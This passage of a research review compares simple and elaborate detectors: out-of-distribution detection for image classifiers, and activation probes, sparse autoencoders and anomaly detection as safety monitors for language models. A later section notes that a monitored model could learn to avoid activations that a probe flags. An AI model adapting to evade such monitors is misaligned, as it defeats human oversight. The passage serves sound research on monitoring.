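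Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced one to a benchmark of scanned documents that counted memos as OOD even though the classifier had been trained on them. On this benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5%, and a detector based on switching off parts of the network had 32.6%. When the classifier was retrained without memos, the AUROCs rose to 93.7% and 91.1%.

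Balachandran still found the same kind of gap as Li and colleagues in 19 settings without this fault. A linear classifier trained on labeled OOD examples separated OOD inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it.

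## The episode as a precedent for detection methods in AI safety

Some proposed safety monitors for language models use the model's internal activations, which might reveal a harmful request or a dishonest answer that the text alone would not show. In this field too, elaborate detectors have mostly failed to beat simple ones in side-by-side tests. The studies below don't compare their results with those for image classifiers, so the parallel is an inference.

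### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. For the activations $h$ at one layer, it computes

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

A high score means that a property such as harmful intent is probably present. Researchers usually fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression on examples labeled as having or lacking the property.

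A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

$$h \approx b' + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The coefficients $z_j$ are called latents, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept people can understand, such as mentions of living rooms. To turn an SAE into a detector, they pick the latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples and train a linear probe on only those. A probe with so few inputs might be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

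### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. As baselines, they applied five ordinary methods to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and a small neural network.

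For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added to the choices. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. They then tried four harder conditions, where they expected SAEs to help:

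- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Imbalanced classes, with between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- Wrong labels, with up to half the training labels flipped.
- Covariate shift, with altered test prompts on eight tasks, some of them translated into another language.

SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of the four settings. For wrong labels and covariate shift, the validation data would not have represented the test data well, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. Under covariate shift, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 99% in English but only 64% after translation into French, because it responded mainly to the English words.

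Using validation data for selection guards against the tuning advantage that ODIN had when its inventors tuned it on test OOD data. The selection still wasn't perfectly neutral, because the team favored the SAEs by using test results to decide which ones to include, and favored the baselines by using the layer where they did best.

The clearest match with the image episode concerns a weak baseline. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined information from a whole prompt. Their method took each latent's maximum over all the tokens, which are the words and word pieces that the model reads. Their baseline did the same with each raw activation, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. A stronger baseline is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

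$$s = \sum_t a_t \, v^\top h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q^\top h_u}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training sets both $q$ and $v$. The share of tasks on which the SAE probe won depended heavily on the comparison:

| SAE probe | Baselines | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
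| Better of the two | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent wins disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole prompt. Vaze and colleagues had similarly removed most of a rival method's lead over MSP by training MSP's classifier properly. Bricken and colleagues had also used only one dataset, which may have happened to suit SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the dataset.

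In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe their newer results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post by their team. But better baselines don't settle every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that studies with positive results also differ in their features, classifiers and ways of combining tokens, so nobody has isolated the cause of each difference in results.

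SAEs did keep a lead in one unusual case. CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, appears to contain many wrong labels. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences where they disagreed, a probe using a single SAE latent, which has little room to learn labeling mistakes, matched the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

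### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried SAEs on a task closer to safety monitoring, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks (text added to get a model to comply with a harmful request). They also disguised harmless tasks as harmful ones, for example by asking the model only to find synonyms for words in a dangerous request. They call the test prompts out-of-distribution, but the probe only has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, not flag unfamiliar prompts.

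An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 100% on the training and validation prompts and about 99.9% on the new ones. The best single SAE latent did much worse. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap, and using five or more latents closed most of it, though the sparse probes still handled the new prompts less well. SAEs also lose some information when they rebuild the activations. On ordinary test prompts, a linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations did almost as well as one trained on the originals, but on the new prompts it was 0.048 behind.

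None of the four causes from the image episode explains this result, because there was no published gain to shrink, only a prediction that SAE probes would perform better on new prompts. The SAEs also helped improve the baseline. One latent separated the classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless training set contained questions. Smith and colleagues then removed such differences, which a linear probe might otherwise have learned. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring data, but moved their research to other methods.

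The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test had the wrong target, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce sparse probes that generalize better than ordinary probes. He thinks it would be fairer to have people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of those latents. A member of the DeepMind team replied that safety researchers care about harmful intent, so failing to isolate it counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

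Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something like Marks's test on a small scale, with a language model in place of a person. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the team removed the least relevant. On two tasks with covariate shift, this raised the AUROC by 2.4 and 5.2 points, much less than the shift had lowered it.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

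Probes need examples of the behavior they are meant to catch. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to work without such examples by learning what a model's normal internal processing looks like and flagging departures from it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the goal with a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The prediction may be the same whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the cameras, so a monitor has to detect that the model reached it for a different reason. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons".

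Mechanistic anomaly detection resembles OOD detection more closely than probing does, because the detector trains only on normal cases. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it at the research group EleutherAI in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a flawed rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors were trained only on easy questions with names from the first group, then had to recognize when a model was following the flawed rule on hard questions with new names.

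The simple detectors applied a distance score to the raw activations, either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbors are. The mechanistic detectors applied the same scores to estimates of how the model's answer would change if researchers replaced part of its activations with average values. A variant, called probe shift here, estimated how these replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer. The table gives the mean AUROC.

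| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Raw activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Effects on the answer | Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Effects on the answer | Local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| SAE latents | Number never active in training | – | 73.7% |

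The best mechanistic detector leads by 0.6 points on Mistral and trails by 2.5 on Llama. Even the lead on Mistral is uncertain, because EleutherAI's *MAD research update* had earlier reported 87.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on that model's raw activations, higher than for any mechanistic detector. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

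The SAE detector succeeded and failed in almost the same cases as the Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers. The detectors based on effects differed more from it, and on Llama's sentiment questions the probe-shift version did substantially better than the raw activations. But Johnston and colleagues found that simply combining the two kinds of features didn't improve detection.

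Extra information produced a larger gain. A score that also used unlabeled test data, and could therefore draw on patterns across a whole batch, reached 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama, again from raw activations. This fits the image results, where outlier images and broader training helped more than a new formula.

The original version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing. This flaw gave detectors a surface cue, like the noise in badly resized images, but the cue made the whole approach look better and didn't specifically favor the elaborate detectors. A simple method averaged 95% on this version. With more names, the Mahalanobis distance did no better on any dataset except modular addition, and often did much worse.

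EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and gave the work a lower priority. On questions about sentiment and city populations, Llama had learned the flawed rule, but the detectors averaged close to chance.

### Results from 2026

Two studies from February 2026 suggest that the usual tests of SAEs measured the wrong thing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs tested accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. Good reconstruction, a standard measure of an SAE's quality, is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the right concepts.

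The same paper also reports on SAEs trained on real language models with some parts fixed at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.87 compared with 0.90 on a test of how well people or programs can describe the latents. The problem is partly a missing baseline, since 0.72 looks less impressive next to 0.69. The result resembles the ImageNet-OOD experiments in which detectors responded to blur and noise even on untrained networks.

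*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses artificial data with known features, which rules out wrong labels as an explanation for the SAEs' poor results. Linear probes reached 0.974 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes had labels for every feature they were meant to detect, so some advantage is unsurprising.

A newer SAE design shows how much the choice of test can matter. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) learn a transformation of the activations together with the dictionary. On SAEBench, whose 36 probing tasks come from eight text datasets, their SAE beat the existing ones they compared it with. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the improvement was only marginal, and in one setting an older design did better. Nothing suggests that the team chose SAEBench because the gain was larger there.

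On SAEBench, the new SAE also beat the raw activations when Noroozi and colleagues limited both to between 1 and 32 inputs. An SAE is designed to put a concept into a few latents, whereas a language model may spread it over thousands of activation values. An ordinary linear probe can use all of those values, so this result doesn't mean that the SAE beat one.

The advantage of SAEs is clearer when there are no labels for the unwanted behavior. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applied an existing anomaly detector, CVDD, to both raw activations and SAE latents. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, using the latents instead of raw activations raised mean AUROC from 69.2% to 80.6%. Restricting the detector to certain latents added a further 11.9 points on one large model and 9.0 on another, but changed the result by at most 1.4 points on the other four.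 EleutherAI, by contrast, found that SAE latents did no better than raw activations. The two studies used different models, detectors and kinds of anomaly, and no common test has yet shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

Strong baselines can also fail under new conditions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, reports that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs. Its remedy is a more specialized probe called MultiMax, which uses the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average so that a long harmless passage doesn't dilute a short harmful one.

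### Where the analogy breaks

These papers have little connection to the OOD literature. Johnston and colleagues say that many of their methods come from outlier detection, and they tried a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which did poorly. But they cite neither Hendrycks and Gimpel nor OpenOOD. Kantamneni and colleagues don't cite Hendrycks and Gimpel either. Smith and colleagues relate their results to other work on SAEs and probes. The resemblance is in the pattern of results, and there are three important differences.

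First, a language model has no fixed list of classes. An image classifier's MSP measures its confidence in the label that a user wants to check. A language model instead gives probabilities for the next token, and several continuations may be equally good, so a low top probability needn't mean that anything is wrong. "Harmful intent" isn't one of the options, so a linear probe has to learn it from labeled examples. That makes the probe more like the classifiers that Li and colleagues and Balachandran trained on labeled OOD data than like the MSP. The simple method that held up in the image tests used no examples of what it had to detect, but the best method in the probing tests used many. Anomaly detection is a closer match, but its simple baseline, the Mahalanobis distance, was one of the elaborate methods compared with the MSP in the image tests.

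Second, a monitored model, unlike the photographs in a test set, may adapt to its monitor. It could learn to avoid the activations that a probe flags, especially if developers train it against the probe's score. None of these comparisons measures such adaptation. The jailbreaks in the DeepMind test were fixed in advance, and Johnston and colleagues trained their models to follow a flawed rule, with no reward for hiding it. In a side experiment, EleutherAI detected adversarial images for an ordinary classifier with an AUROC of about 80%, but did no better than chance with a classifier trained to resist them. It didn't test images designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, and Hein and colleagues' noise images show how badly a detector can do against inputs chosen to defeat it. A ranking on fixed data is therefore weak evidence of which monitor would be hardest to evade.

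Third, serious failures may be so rare that developers have only a few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, adding many negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 4.5 points for spam (1,750 negatives) and 5.5 points for honesty (340 negatives). Adding spam messages written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many generated messages made the probes worse.

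These gains didn't clearly carry over to new data. When the spam probes moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 1.2 points but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so detecting it doesn't guarantee success with a new and complex kind of misalignment.

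Scarce examples also make a monitor hard to evaluate. Half of the test examples in these experiments were positive, which a developer with three known failures couldn't arrange. With five positive test cases, missing one more lowers the measured detection rate by 20 points, far more than most differences between detectors in this field. When failures are rare, most alarms are false, as with ODIN and the house numbers. In a million ordinary conversations, a probe with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms.
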